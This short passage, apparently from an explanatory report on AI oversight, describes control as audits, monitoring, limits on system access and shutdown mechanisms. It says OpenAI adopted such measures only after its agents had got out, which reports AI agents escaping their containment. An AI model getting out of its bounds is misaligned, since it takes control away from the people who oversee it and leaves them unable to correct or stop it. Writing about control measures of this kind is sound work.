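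For them, control goes beyond a person approving each step to include audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach, and ways to shut it down. OpenAI's repairs before 1 October were largely measures like these, but OpenAI made them only after its agents had got out.
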